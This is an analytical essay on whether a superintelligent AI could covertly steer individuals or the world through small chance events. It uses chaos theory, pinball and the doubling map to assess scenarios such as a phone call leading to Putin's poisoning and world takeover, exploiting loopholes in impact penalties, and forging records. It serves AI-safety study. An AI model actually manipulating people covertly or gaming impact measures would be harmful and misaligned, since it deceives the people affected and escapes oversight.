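# Whether a superintelligent system could steer a person's future through small chance events

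## The argument and what it assumes

Some people who think about artificial intelligence believe that a superintelligence could direct a person's life through events too small to notice. Superintelligence here means a system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, though still bound by physical law. Such a system might place a wrong-number call or delay a delivery van for forty seconds, and let ordinary cause and effect produce the result it intended. It would not have to threaten the person or even speak to them. Most people can name a friendship or a job that depended on an accident of this kind. The claim is that a system that understood the consequences well enough could use such events deliberately, while the person saw them as accidents.

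People had talked about the idea for years, but Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson had found no written example when they described it in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Friedman's 2025 post about a phone call in Tbilisi has since provided one. In Heninger and Johnson's version, an AI locked in a box makes a remark, the listener uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends with factories building the means to kill everyone. They think this story is ridiculous because the chain will at some point pass through something whose future no intelligence can predict.

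Both sides agree that a small event, such as a phone call, can redirect a person's life. Believers conclude that a superintelligent system could use small interventions to steer that life. Skeptics reply that many other small events can also redirect it, and that the system arranged none of those and knows about few of them.

### How much steering

How plausible the claim is depends on how much control the system is supposed to have. Suppose a system delays a woman by four minutes so that she misses her train.

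The weakest form of steering is shifting the odds. If ten in a hundred people in her position fall into serious debt within five years, perhaps eleven in a hundred do after such a delay. The effect is visible only across many cases, and the delay most likely changes nothing for her.

In the middle form, the system steers a person to a broad outcome. For example, a particular woman ends up in debt, whether through a lost job, a bad loan or an expensive divorce. In the strongest form, the system brings about a particular event, such as her signing a certain loan agreement with a certain lender on the third of March.

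Evidence for a weaker form of the claim gives little support to a stronger one. A trial showing that delays raise the rate of debt by one percentage point would establish that a system can shift the odds, but it would remain about as doubtful as before that a system could bring about a particular loan agreement on the third of March.

Saying that the system *exploits* the woman, rather than just steers her, adds that the system gains something and that she loses by it. This makes the claim harder to satisfy in one way, because ruining her is no use to the system unless it can profit from her ruin. It also makes the claim easier to satisfy, because gains seldom depend on an exact event. A lender profits from a debt whatever caused it, so steering her to a broad outcome is usually enough. With enough people, even shifting the odds can be profitable. Raising the chance of debt by one percentage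 point across a million people creates about ten thousand extra debtors, and the system need never know which people it pushed into debt. That would be exploitation of a population, though, and wouldn't count as steering any one of those lives.

### Laplace's intellect

The strongest form of the argument draws on an intellect imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814. It knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could analyse all of this, so it would see the future as clearly as the past. According to The Information Philosopher's *Laplace's Demon*, Laplace was extending an idea of Leibniz. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the intellect's powers into computational omniscience (it can calculate any future state arbitrarily fast), dynamical omniscience (it has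 the true laws of motion) and observational omniscience (it has the exact present state). A superintelligence that is part of the physical world has none of these in full. Its instruments have finite precision and its computers finite speed. To steer a person's future, it would also have to act, while Laplace's intellect only observes.

In some systems, almost exact knowledge of the present gives almost exact knowledge of the future, which is how astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this fails wherever chaos occurs.

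A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they change everything. If two copies of the system start a small distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate of error. In a chaotic system λ is positive. The formula holds only while the distance is small, because the two copies move within a limited range and cannot drift apart for ever.

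Now let δ₀ be the error in a forecaster's knowledge of the present, and let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Beyond this time the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. A measurement a thousand times finer adds about 6.9/λ to the horizon, and making it a thousand times finer again adds only the same amount. Using intelligence to build better instruments therefore yields steadily less additional foresight for the same effort.

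*Predictability*, a long review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, warns that the horizon formula is too naive for realistic systems. The exponent λ is an average, and errors can grow faster or slower than that for long stretches. It also describes infinitesimally small errors, while real errors are finite and may grow at a different rate once they are large. In the atmosphere, there may be a limit of a few weeks on prediction that no improvement in measurement can lift. The formula is still the right starting point because it shows what a small push can and can't do.

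### A push in the doubling map

The doubling map is about the simplest chaotic system. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, if there is one. Repeating this from 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4. Any small error doubles at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2.

The steps are easiest to follow in binary, where each one deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place left. The first digit is 0 if the number is in the lower half of the range and 1 if it is in the upper half.

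Suppose a controller knows the starting number to within 2⁻²⁰, roughly one part in a million. That amounts to knowing its first twenty binary digits. The controller's goal is to have the number in the upper half after 14 steps, when the fifteenth digit will have moved to the front. If that digit is 1, the controller can leave things alone. If it is 0, the controller adds 2⁻¹⁵ to the starting number, a push of about 0.00003, and the digit flips. Fourteen doublings turn the push into

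2⁻¹⁵ × 2¹⁴ = 1/2

while the controller's error has become

2⁻²⁰ × 2¹⁴ = 1/64.

The push has moved the number from one half of the range to the other, and the controller still knows its position to within 1/64. In this case the push does select the outcome. Someone who believes a phone call could steer a person's future has something like this in mind, and the idea is coherent.

Six steps later, at step 20, the error has doubled to 1, which is the whole range, and the leading digit is the twenty-first, which the controller never knew. No single earlier push, however large, can select where the number will be at that step, because it only shifts the number from one unknown position to another.

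Chaos multiplies the controller's push and its error about the number by the same factor. The push began 32 times larger than the error, and its effect was still 32 times larger at step 14. Sensitivity therefore gives no control by itself. The controller succeeded because its error was smaller than the push it needed to make, and because it chose a target that came up before the error had grown to cover the whole range.

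The example also shows how much easier it is to steer toward a broad outcome than an exact one. At step 14 the controller still knows six digits, so with a free choice of pushes smaller than 2⁻¹⁴ it could have put the number into any one of 64 equal slots. At step 19 it knows only one digit and can choose only between the two halves. Settling for a half instead of a sixty-fourth gives the controller five more steps, so a vaguer goal extends the horizon but does not remove it.

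### Repeated correction

So far the controller has made a single push in advance, with no later correction. Engineers call this open-loop control. The alternative is closed-loop (feedback) control, in which the controller measures the system repeatedly and adjusts each time.

Now the controller chooses a path that the doubling map could follow by itself, and the number starts within 2⁻²⁰ of that path. The controller measures every five steps, no more finely than before. In five steps a gap of 2⁻²⁰ widens to 2⁻¹⁵, and a push of about that size, as tiny as the one in the first example, closes it again. By repeating this, the controller can keep the number on its path for a million steps. The prediction horizon is still 20 steps, but the controller never has to predict more than five steps ahead.

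It does need a steady supply of information. Five steps use up five binary digits of its knowledge, so it must gain one bit per step. Boffetta and colleagues reach the same figure by imagining a person who describes a chaotic sequence to a friend on Mars and sends a new reading whenever the friend's error grows too large. The person must send λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) gives a matching minimum for feedback control of unstable linear systems, and *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) proves one for chaotic systems, so a controller needs more information per unit of time when errors grow faster.

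Corrections can work even when their timing is random. *Control-driven critical fluctuations across quantum trajectories* (Pan, Iadecola and colleagues, 2025) describes a doubling map in which a correction that halves the number randomly replaces some of the doublings. When corrections make up more than half of the steps, the number stays near zero. Below that share, it keeps wandering chaotically. Halving a large number is not a small push, so the result is better evidence of how often a controller must act than of how small its pushes can be.

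The prediction horizon limits what a single push can achieve, but it doesn't rule out repeated correction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments like Heninger and Johnson's, objects that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. That seems right, but humans mostly get their way by revising their plans as they go, so the reply doesn't defend a plan that rests on one phone call and ten years of undisturbed consequences. One commenter under *You can't predict a game of pinball* points out that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. A system that reads a woman's messages every day can get by with poor forecasts, but it has to keep intervening, and every intervention gives her another chance to notice a pattern. The more the system relies on correction, the less its method resembles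 steering through a few small chance events.

### Seven assumptions

The doubling map is easy to control because its state is a single number, the controller knows its rule exactly, and nobody else acts on it. To apply to a person's life, the argument requires the following assumptions.

1. The outcome is sensitive to small events. Plenty of outcomes may not be: a woman with a secure job and large savings may stay solvent whichever trains she misses. AI Impacts concedes from the critics' side that for systems with many variables it is hard to prove whether and when they are chaotic.
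2. The system knows the present state well enough. Twenty binary digits have no obvious counterpart in a life, where much of the relevant state is in other people's heads.
3. It has a good enough model of how one thing leads to another.
4. It computes faster than events unfold. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, points out that a prediction is worthless if it takes longer than waiting to see.
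5. It can act at the right place and time. Knowing that a four-minute delay would do the job is no help to a system that can't cause one.
6. It can correct as it goes, or else it needs only a short horizon.
7. Noise and other people do not undo the effect. The woman's brother may lend her the money.

Fixing a particular event with a single push requires nearly all of these assumptions to hold fully. Shifting the odds looks much less demanding, since a system that is unsure of the present can work with probabilities. Frigg and colleagues show that this approach still depends heavily on the third assumption. They imagine a forecaster who predicts the number of fish in a pond, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an equation that is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single week. They ran 1,024 possible starting values forward under both the forecaster's equation and the true one. The two sets of probabilities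 overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, when the forecaster considered what actually happened very unlikely. A forecaster with the true equation and the same imperfect observations still had sound probabilities.

The fish pond is a single example with a single starting state, and a system that is meant only to shift the odds can avoid the problem it raises by experimenting. It can delay half of a large group of people, leave the other half alone, and count who falls into debt. It would not need to model how a missed train leads to a loan, but it would need a great many people to experiment on, and the result would be an average over all of them.

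## A phone call in Tbilisi: the argument in its clearest written form

The economist David Friedman wrote the argument down in a 2025 blog post of short, unconnected pieces. In one of them, "Butterflies, AI, World Conquest and Gods", he suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI might predict the large effects of small causes well enough to take over the world.

The AI calls a number in Tbilisi and hangs up when someone answers. The call sets off a chain of effects that no human could calculate, which leads Vladimir Putin's cook to carelessly take the wrong bottle off a shelf. Putin eats something he is allergic to, and further consequences follow. After the AI does this sort of thing enough times, "the world settles into the desired pattern".

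Friedman had met a fictional version of the idea in fan fiction, where the gods of a fantasy world called Velgarth get their way through convenient accidents. They can see the alternative futures that branch off at every instant and choose among them. Their task is much easier than the AI's, because they can see where a phone call leads, while the AI has to work it out from measurements of the present and a model of how the call would affect a cook.

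The table matches each link of the Tbilisi story to the assumptions it uses, numbered as in the list of seven.

| Link | What has to go right | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Someone answers at a suitable moment | Acting at the right place and time (5) |
| The hang-up | It changes what that person does next | Sensitivity (1), knowledge of the present (2) |
| The effects beyond human calculation | They reach the cook in the form the AI foresaw | Knowledge of the present (2), a good model (3), fast computation (4), a short enough horizon or correction on the way (6), no interference (7) |
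| The wrong bottle | The cook's attention fails at that shelf | Sensitivity (1), knowledge of the present (2), a good model (3) |
| The allergic reaction | Putin eats enough of it, and no doctor undoes the harm | A good model (3), no interference (7) |
| The aftermath | Politics moves the way the AI wants | A good model (3), no interference (7) |
| The repetition | Later calls build on what earlier ones achieved | Acting at the right place and time (5), correction (6) |

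The story combines two forms of steering. In the first, the AI causes a specific event, Putin's poisoning, with a single phone call. In the second, it steers toward a broad outcome by making more calls until the world settles. The second could work even if the first almost never did, because an AI that watches the results between calls can correct its mistakes.

The story of the boxed AI and the changed tone of voice, which AI Impacts recorded from oral tradition, also leaves its middle steps unexplained. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on this story. The boxed AI is in a worse position than the one in Tbilisi because it may get only one remark and can't see what its listener does afterwards, so it can't correct anything.

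AI Impacts also argues that where brain activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. A momentary lapse of attention, like the one that leads a cook to pick up the wrong bottle, could easily result from such activity. Tired cooks presumably have more lapses, and similar bottles are easier to confuse. An AI could use these patterns to make a mistake more likely, but it couldn't use them to predict which evening the mistake would happen.

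### The decimal-place test

Friedman doesn't claim that the trick would work. He thinks whether it would depends on how unpredictable chaos is, and he proposes a test based on a discovery by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz rounded one input of a computer weather model from 0.506127 to 0.506 and got a completely different result, and the difference grew the longer he waited.

Suppose the result in four days depends on the input only to the fourth decimal place, the result in five days to the fifth, and the result in a month to the twentieth. A sufficiently intelligent mind might still predict far enough ahead for its purposes. If the result instead depends on every decimal place, any change, however small, can cause a large one. Friedman finds it hard to see how any AI could then use the effect, though he allows that "maybe a god" could.

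The first possibility is ordinary chaos. If predicting each further day requires one more decimal place of precision, errors grow tenfold a day, and their exponential growth rate λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per day. The doubling map works the same way, but with binary digits.

Stated more carefully, the second possibility is that beyond some date, no finite number of decimal places is enough to steer by. In the doubling map, even the smallest change eventually becomes large, but the controller could still steer because only a limited number of digits mattered by step 14. The atmosphere may be impossible to steer beyond a few weeks, however many digits are known. If the same is true of the events between Tbilisi and the kitchen, better measurement stops helping at some point, and a plan that needs longer than that fails.

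Even with a favourable answer, the AI would still have a lot to measure. The twentieth decimal place of a length in metres is less than a hundred-thousandth of the width of a proton. If the AI needed twenty places, it would have to measure everything that could affect the cook with comparable precision, including the traffic and the cook's brain.

### Missing data and damped effects

Several commenters on Friedman's post raised a related objection. Andy G could believe that an advanced AI with all the data would find the answer, but saw no reason to think it could get that data. Philalethes said, correctly, that perfect prediction needs perfect knowledge of the starting state, but a plan doesn't need perfect prediction, as the doubling map showed.

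DavesNotHere replied that sensitivity is a separate problem from missing data, because an overly sensitive model is hard to use even with ideal data. But the two problems are connected in the formula for the prediction horizon, where missing data increase the initial error δ₀ and sensitivity increases λ. When λ is small, poor data do little harm. If the data and laws were exact, δ₀ would be zero and the horizon infinite, however sensitive the system was. Real data are never exact, so an AI has to deal with both problems at once.

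Another reader, Frog H Emoth, argued that the AI's own heat changes the world it is trying to predict, so its model must contain a model of itself, which must contain another, and so on. A reader called omar answered that an infinite regress can have a finite solution, but thought that modelling the whole universe was probably impossible. The regress seems the smaller problem, because an AI predicting only a short time ahead needs to know the effect of its own heat only about as well as it knows everything else.

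Max More raised a more basic doubt about whether small causes have large effects at all. In More's view, background conditions usually swamp a small cause, and anyone who says otherwise has to identify the feedback that amplifies it. Paul Brinkley used angles to illustrate the difference amplification makes. If two angles start a hundredth of a degree apart and both grow by two degrees at each step, they stay a hundredth of a degree apart. If both double at each step, the gap between them doubles too, as in the doubling map.

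More is probably right about most phone calls. Someone in Tbilisi picks up, hears nothing and goes back to lunch. To steer a person's future through such a call, the AI needs a path along which the call's effects grow while other disturbances die out. That condition is hard to meet, because if a silent call can upset a cook's kitchen routine, so can an ordinary call from the cook's sister.

### Butterfly effects on purpose

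AI safety researchers had discussed deliberate butterfly effects before Friedman, while looking for a way to stop an AI from causing harmful side effects. They wanted to penalise the AI for changing the world too much, which requires an impact measure, a way of scoring how much an action changes. Chaos makes such a measure hard to define, since almost anything a machine does will eventually alter the weather.

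Arbital's *Low impact*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a loophole in penalizing an AI for its impact on the world. If every action eventually moves all the air molecules in the atmosphere, every action may receive the maximum penalty. The penalty then gives the AI no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose.

Daniel Filan, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, turned this into a test case called "Chaotic Hurricanes" in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019). An AI must cool a data centre. Whatever it does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, while the total number stays about the same. It can do nothing, it can cool the centre normally, in which case the hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value, or it can engulf industrial nations in hurricanes so that they can no longer emit the greenhouse gases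 that make the centre hard to cool. Filan wants the AI to cool the centre normally. A measure that only counts hurricanes would score the second and third options the same.

Victoria Krakovna, another safety researcher, raised the incentive problem in the discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. Humans deal with this by taking responsibility only for effects that are easy to predict. An AI that followed the same rule might have a reason to cause butterfly effects deliberately, because they wouldn't count against it. The easiest remedy Krakovna could see was to limit how well the AI can model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

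None of this shows that an AI could aim a hurricane. Filan assumes that ability to test whether a proposed safeguard would cope with it. The loophole is also odd, because an AI that causes an effect on purpose must have foreseen it. Arbital considers a patch that would penalise only foreseeable effects, but worries that it would excuse an AI that releases poison without knowing who will be hurt. The patch would still penalise an aimed hurricane if "foreseeable" means foreseeable by the AI. The loophole Krakovna describes arises when people go by what they could have foreseen themselves.

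Another case Filan discusses is closer to steering one person. An AI is making breakfast for Charlie, a fickle swing voter whose vote will decide an election. Alice will win if Charlie eats apricots, and Bob will win if Charlie eats biscuits. Charlie would enjoy the biscuits more. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who invented the case, thought the AI should make the biscuits. Filan is less sure, because an AI free to decide many such close outcomes could have too much influence over how the world develops.

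The breakfast is easier to believe than the phone call because it leads to the vote in one step. The AI only has to find someone close to a decision and identify what will tip them, without tracing a disturbance across a continent. A real-life counterpart would be a woman who is one late fee away from missing a loan payment. But most people aren't that close on most days, so a system trying to ruin one particular woman might have to wait a long time.

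### Multiplying the links

A rough calculation shows how much the length of the chain matters. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the reliability of such links. Suppose a plan has ten links and fails if any one of them goes wrong. Suppose also that each link goes as foreseen 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. The whole plan then works with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

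If each of the ten links has a 50% chance of working, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For the plan to work nine times in ten, each link would have to be about 99% reliable.

The product may be too pessimistic, because the outcome can come about in another way. The cook might take the wrong bottle for reasons unconnected with Tbilisi. So suppose that a surprise at any link flips the final outcome between two possibilities, and that a second surprise flips it back. With ten links at 90%, the system ends up with the outcome it wanted with probability

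(1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.55,

where 0.8 is the difference between 90% and 10%. That is a little better than tossing a coin. At 50% per link it is exactly a coin toss.

Commenters on Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* argued about this second kind of chain. The post assumes that AIs can't "unravel chaos and entropy" and must at some point work with averages such as temperature. The commenters considered an AI whose answer to a question makes someone sneeze, which changes whether a hurricane occurs. One compared the hurricane to the combined result of a million events, any of which can flip the outcome. Knowing about the sneeze then barely helps the AI predict the hurricane unless it also knows nearly all the other events nearly perfectly. Even if it knew each of them with 99.99% reliability, its advantage over a coin toss would be around one part in 10⁸⁷.

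The commenter on the other side accepted that the difficulty grows exponentially, defended the sneeze as an extreme example that makes the point clear, and then gave a more plausible case. Someone asks the AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The answer completes a proof that physicists turn out to need, and their work leads to a new source of energy. This chain is long too, but at each link people want the next step to happen and will try again if something goes wrong. The chain could therefore survive many accidents, such as missed trains. It is also easier to foresee and depends very little on chance.

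### Choosing among many calls

A believer could object that the AI can consider a million possible calls and pick the best, but this helps only if its forecasts differ between calls. Suppose a thousand of the million would work. If the forecasts all look the same, the AI can do no better than pick at random, and its chance of success is 0.1% however many calls it considers.

Now suppose the AI recognises 90% of the calls that would work but also wrongly approves 10% of those that wouldn't. It approves 900 good calls and 99,900 bad ones, so an approved call works about 0.9% of the time. That is nine times better than chance but still far too low for a plan that must succeed. If it wrongly approved only one bad call in ten thousand, about 90% of its approved calls would work. Having many calls to choose from is therefore valuable to an AI that can already forecast very well. Beyond the prediction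 horizon, the AI can no longer tell which calls would work, so having more of them doesn't help.

Shortening the chain would help much more. A chain of three links that each work 90% of the time works 73% of the time. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to prefer less chaotic plans because they are easier to make. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* starts from a similar idea but reaches the opposite conclusion, that critics who rely on chaos would have to rule out every way around the chaotic parts. Both points count against the phone call, since an AI that could manage the Tbilisi plan could surely find a way to bribe the cook. The call's advantage is secrecy, because nobody would connect it with the bottle.

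### One decisive try and many small ones

If each call has a 0.1% chance of working, a thousand independent calls give a 63% chance that at least one does, and three thousand give 95%. But the 0.1% has to be an increase over the chance that the same thing would have happened anyway. Cooks sometimes take the wrong bottle without a call, and an AI whose calls don't raise that rate gains nothing by making them. And if one silent call can change history, the 999 that failed can change it too, in ways the AI didn't choose.

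Repetition works better when small gains add up. Commenting on Friedman's post, omar gave poker as an example. A glint off a watch can distract a dealer cutting the deck and change every later hand, yet skilled players usually still win. A player who wins 51% of even-money hands has almost no advantage in a single hand, but has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands.

Friedman replied that predicting the future differs from controlling it. He thought the ability omar described would let an AI influence the future, though not by very much. Omar answered that small advantages compound, as they would for an investor who gained an extra 1% a month. Over ten years that multiplies the investor's money by 3.3. This is a fair reply to "not by very much", but it doesn't remove Friedman's distinction, because the investor profits from price movements without having to cause them. An AI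 that grew rich this way could use the money to influence people, but that would be a more ordinary kind of power than steering them through accidents.

Small effects can also accumulate in one person's life. If a system arranged enough minor mishaps to cost a woman 1% of her savings every month, she would have about 55% left after five years. Each mishap does its damage at once, so no long chain of consequences is needed. But the system would have to keep this up for all five years, and she could undo much of it by changing banks or getting a raise.

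## Pinball: how fast prediction fails, and whether that limits skill

Pinball is far simpler to predict than a cook's evening. A player shoots a steel ball up a sloping board, where it bounces off obstacles and scores points, and uses two flippers at the bottom to stop it from falling out between them. In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated that no intelligence, however great, could foresee the ball's path as far as 12 bounces ahead. Few people dispute that some such limit exists, but people disagree about whether it limits how well anyone can play.

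### One bounce

Heninger reduces the machine to three round disks of radius R near the top of a flat, frictionless board. The disks form an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between any two of them. The ball keeps the same speed when it bounces. The player wants it to bounce among the disks for as long as possible, because a ball up there can't get past the flippers.

A ball that heads for the exact centre of a disk comes straight back. Usually it is a little off centre, and the distance by which its line of travel misses the centre is the impact parameter, b. The ball then strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with

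b = R sin θ.

The ball leaves the surface at the same angle it arrived at, so it returns at an angle of 2θ to its incoming path.

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes the disk slightly further round, where the tilt differs by dθ. The two differences are related by

db = R cos θ dθ.

The balls leave with an angle of 2dθ between their paths. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, this means that

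new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error.

Heninger uses a radius R of 2 cm and a gap L of 5 cm, so 2L/R is 5 and the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. This happens because the disk is curved. Two balls on parallel paths would stay parallel after hitting a flat wall.

### Twelve bounces

After N bounces the error is at least 5ᴺ times its original size. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom.

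| Bounces | Error in the ball's position | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm | an atom |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm | a small virus |
| 8 | 0.04 mm | the width of a fine hair |
| 10 | 1 mm | a grain of sand |
| 12 | 2.4 cm | more than the radius of a disk |

The last row follows from 5¹², which is about 2.4 × 10⁸. If one of two such paths now hits the middle of a disk, the other misses it.

Better instruments help very little. In the formula for the prediction horizon, the growth rate of error λ is ln 5 per bounce, or about 1.6. A camera that locates the ball to a thousandth of a millimetre gives about six bounces of foresight. Measuring 10,000 times more finely, which means to the width of an atom, adds

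ln(10,000)/ln 5 ≈ 5.7,

or fewer than six extra bounces. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and more precisely machined boards might predict better than humans after eight bounces, but it would reach the limit soon afterwards.

The limit of twelve bounces is a rough figure. Heninger leaves out the gap between the two paths before a bounce and the angle between them when they reach the next disk. Including both raises the error's growth to nearly sevenfold per bounce for a ball that keeps striking the disks almost head-on, and lowers the limit to about ten bounces. Heninger also treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm across, so its centre turns back well short of the disk and the error has less distance in which to grow. Correcting for this as well reduces the growth to about threefold per bounce and raises the limit to around 17.

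Heninger also says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible, even in theory, to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Under this principle, the more precisely the ball's position is known, the less certain its velocity must be. The claim seems too strong for a whole steel ball, because the effect shrinks as mass increases. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an error millions of times smaller than an atom. Atomic precision is better thought of as a practical limit, since the colliding surfaces are made of jittering atoms. But even with the smallest error that quantum mechanics allows, Heninger's fivefold growth per bounce would make the ball's path unpredictable after a little over 20 bounces.

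A fully quantum calculation would not predict the ball any better. In Heninger's account, the calculation represents the ball as a small packet of waves whose centre follows the classical path and whose width grows as fast as the classical error. A bounce or two after the twelfth, the packet has spread across the whole machine, so the calculation gives some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere.

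### Low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson conclude from examples like this one that humans may be close to the best possible performance at a task for either of two reasons. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, where most children learn to force a draw. Or it may have what Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling, meaning that even a superintelligence would be bad at it. AI Impacts puts planning a pinball shot through more than a few bounces in this second group. Chess belongs in neither group, because computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997.

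In relatively simple chaotic systems, a forecaster who can't predict the exact motion for long can often still predict its statistics. Nobody can say where one ball will be after 30 bounces, but someone who has watched ten thousand balls could say what share of them exit the disks on the left. For a person, the equivalent is knowing how many women in her position fall into debt. If the goal is only to shift the odds, a system may need no more than these statistics.

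Even statistical predictions can fail. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose long-run averages drift unpredictably, and others that settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. They expect that a superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the many details that chaos has made unpredictable.

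Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters more for short-term goals than for long-term ones, and that humans aided by narrower AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where there is chaos, but finds their conclusion unlikely, because humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable and intelligence gives some advantage even when there is chaos.

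AI Impacts also names two ways around a low ceiling on skill. One is to engineer the system so that the chaos disappears or stops mattering. For example, engineers can make a solid object run on a track, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. In pinball, cutting a groove into the board would be enough.

The groove shows a weak step in Heninger's argument. Heninger reasons that if the idealised game is unpredictable, a real machine must be too, because it is more complicated. Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024) relies on a similar rule, that reality is unlikely to be simpler than the idealised mathematics. The rule is useful there because someone who knows that a proposed method can't handle chaos can drop it early and save money. It is sensible for things that nobody designed, but people often add parts to a machine to make it more predictable, such as the ramps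 in real pinball machines.

A system could try something similar with a person. If it got a woman onto a fixed salary and a long lease, with every bill on automatic payment, her finances would be easier to predict and perhaps easier to steer. But arranging that would take much more than a wrong-number call, and she would know about every part of it.

The other way to get past the ceiling is to control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. This is possible under some circumstances, and physicists have done it in the laboratory. AI Impacts extends the possibility to people, who "might still be controllable" even if they are unpredictable. It therefore expects only some chaotic systems to be truly unpredictable, and thinks each case has to be checked. This is a more cautious conclusion than one would draw from the pinball calculation alone.

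### Branwen's reply

The essayist Gwern Branwen was the commenter who pointed out that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. In the rest of the comment, Branwen fiercely attacks Heninger's conclusion. Branwen accepts the calculation but objects that it describes a ball nobody touches after the launch, while skill at pinball consists of touching the ball at the right moments. Branwen asks whether the conclusion about skill would have changed if the answer had been 13 bounces, or 1,200. If not, the number did nothing to support it.

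Heninger had anticipated part of this. Expert players catch and hold the ball on a flipper, then carefully shoot it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. They try to keep the ball away from the parts of the board where it bounces chaotically, because a ball they can't predict may drop straight between the flippers. Heninger thinks this confirms that there is a ceiling, because nobody can do well in the chaotic region and players improve by developing their skill elsewhere.

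Branwen thinks it amounts to conceding the whole argument. A player who can keep hitting the ramp can keep scoring until they collapse from lack of sleep or the score counter overflows. Branwen says professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. Branwen replies that the debate isn't about whether a superintelligence's play would be interesting.

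Branwen is right about skill. Heninger writes that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But the ramp shot works consistently, and it doesn't require knowing where the ball would have gone among the disks. Branwen gives an extreme example of an agent with two possible actions. The first leads into an environment that is unpredictable even one step ahead, and the second earns the largest possible reward. An agent that learns from experience will end up always choosing the second, so it will get the largest reward without knowing anything about the chaotic environment.

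Branwen's examples of fast control rely on speed and involve little intelligence. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it in place, and the systems that hold it work by reacting quickly. A Japanese laboratory built a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the opponent's hand with a high-speed camera. It responds to the shape the hand is about to make, so it doesn't need to model what the opponent is thinking.

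The same method would work in Heninger's game if the player could nudge the ball after every bounce. If the player can measure and correct the ball's course to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error grows to about five thousandths by the next disk, and another small nudge removes it. The ball could bounce among the disks for as long as the player kept correcting it. Heninger's statement that nobody can keep it there for more than 12 bounces is true only if nobody touches the ball after the launch. In ordinary play nobody can touch it there, because the flippers don't reach that far.

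An agent with enough power can also change the machine instead of predicting it. Branwen listed a few ways in the reply and many more in *Hacking Pinball High Scores* (2025). The player could move the ball with magnets, block its way out with nylon thread, or bribe the owner to edit the high-score table. Someone who only needs to convince other people could hire a professional to play, or change their legal name to the record holder's. The list is meant as an exercise in thinking like an attacker, and a proof about bouncing balls doesn't rule out these methods.

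Some of these tricks have counterparts outside the arcade. In the earlier loan example, the woman is supposed to sign the agreement on the third of March. A system with access to the lender's records could forge her signature, so that the debt appeared on that day without the system having to predict or steer anything she did. But when the first bill arrived, she would be unlikely to think the debt was an accident.

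Branwen's further claim, that the sensitivity of an unstable system is "conserved", is harder to accept. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted it when readers were arguing about whether chaos limits AI. On this view, a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be extremely insensitive at others, so a controller can learn where the sensitive points are and avoid them without measuring anything to infinite precision.

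That describes a pinball machine well, since the disks make the ball's path hard to predict and the ramps don't, but it isn't true of chaotic systems in general. The doubling map doubles every small error at every step, whatever the current number, so a controller can't steer to a region where errors grow more slowly. A person's life presumably has both predictable and unpredictable parts. Whether a woman will pay her rent this month may be almost as predictable as a ramp shot, while who she sits next to on a train may depend on a few seconds at the ticket barrier.

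### Whether the argument proves too much

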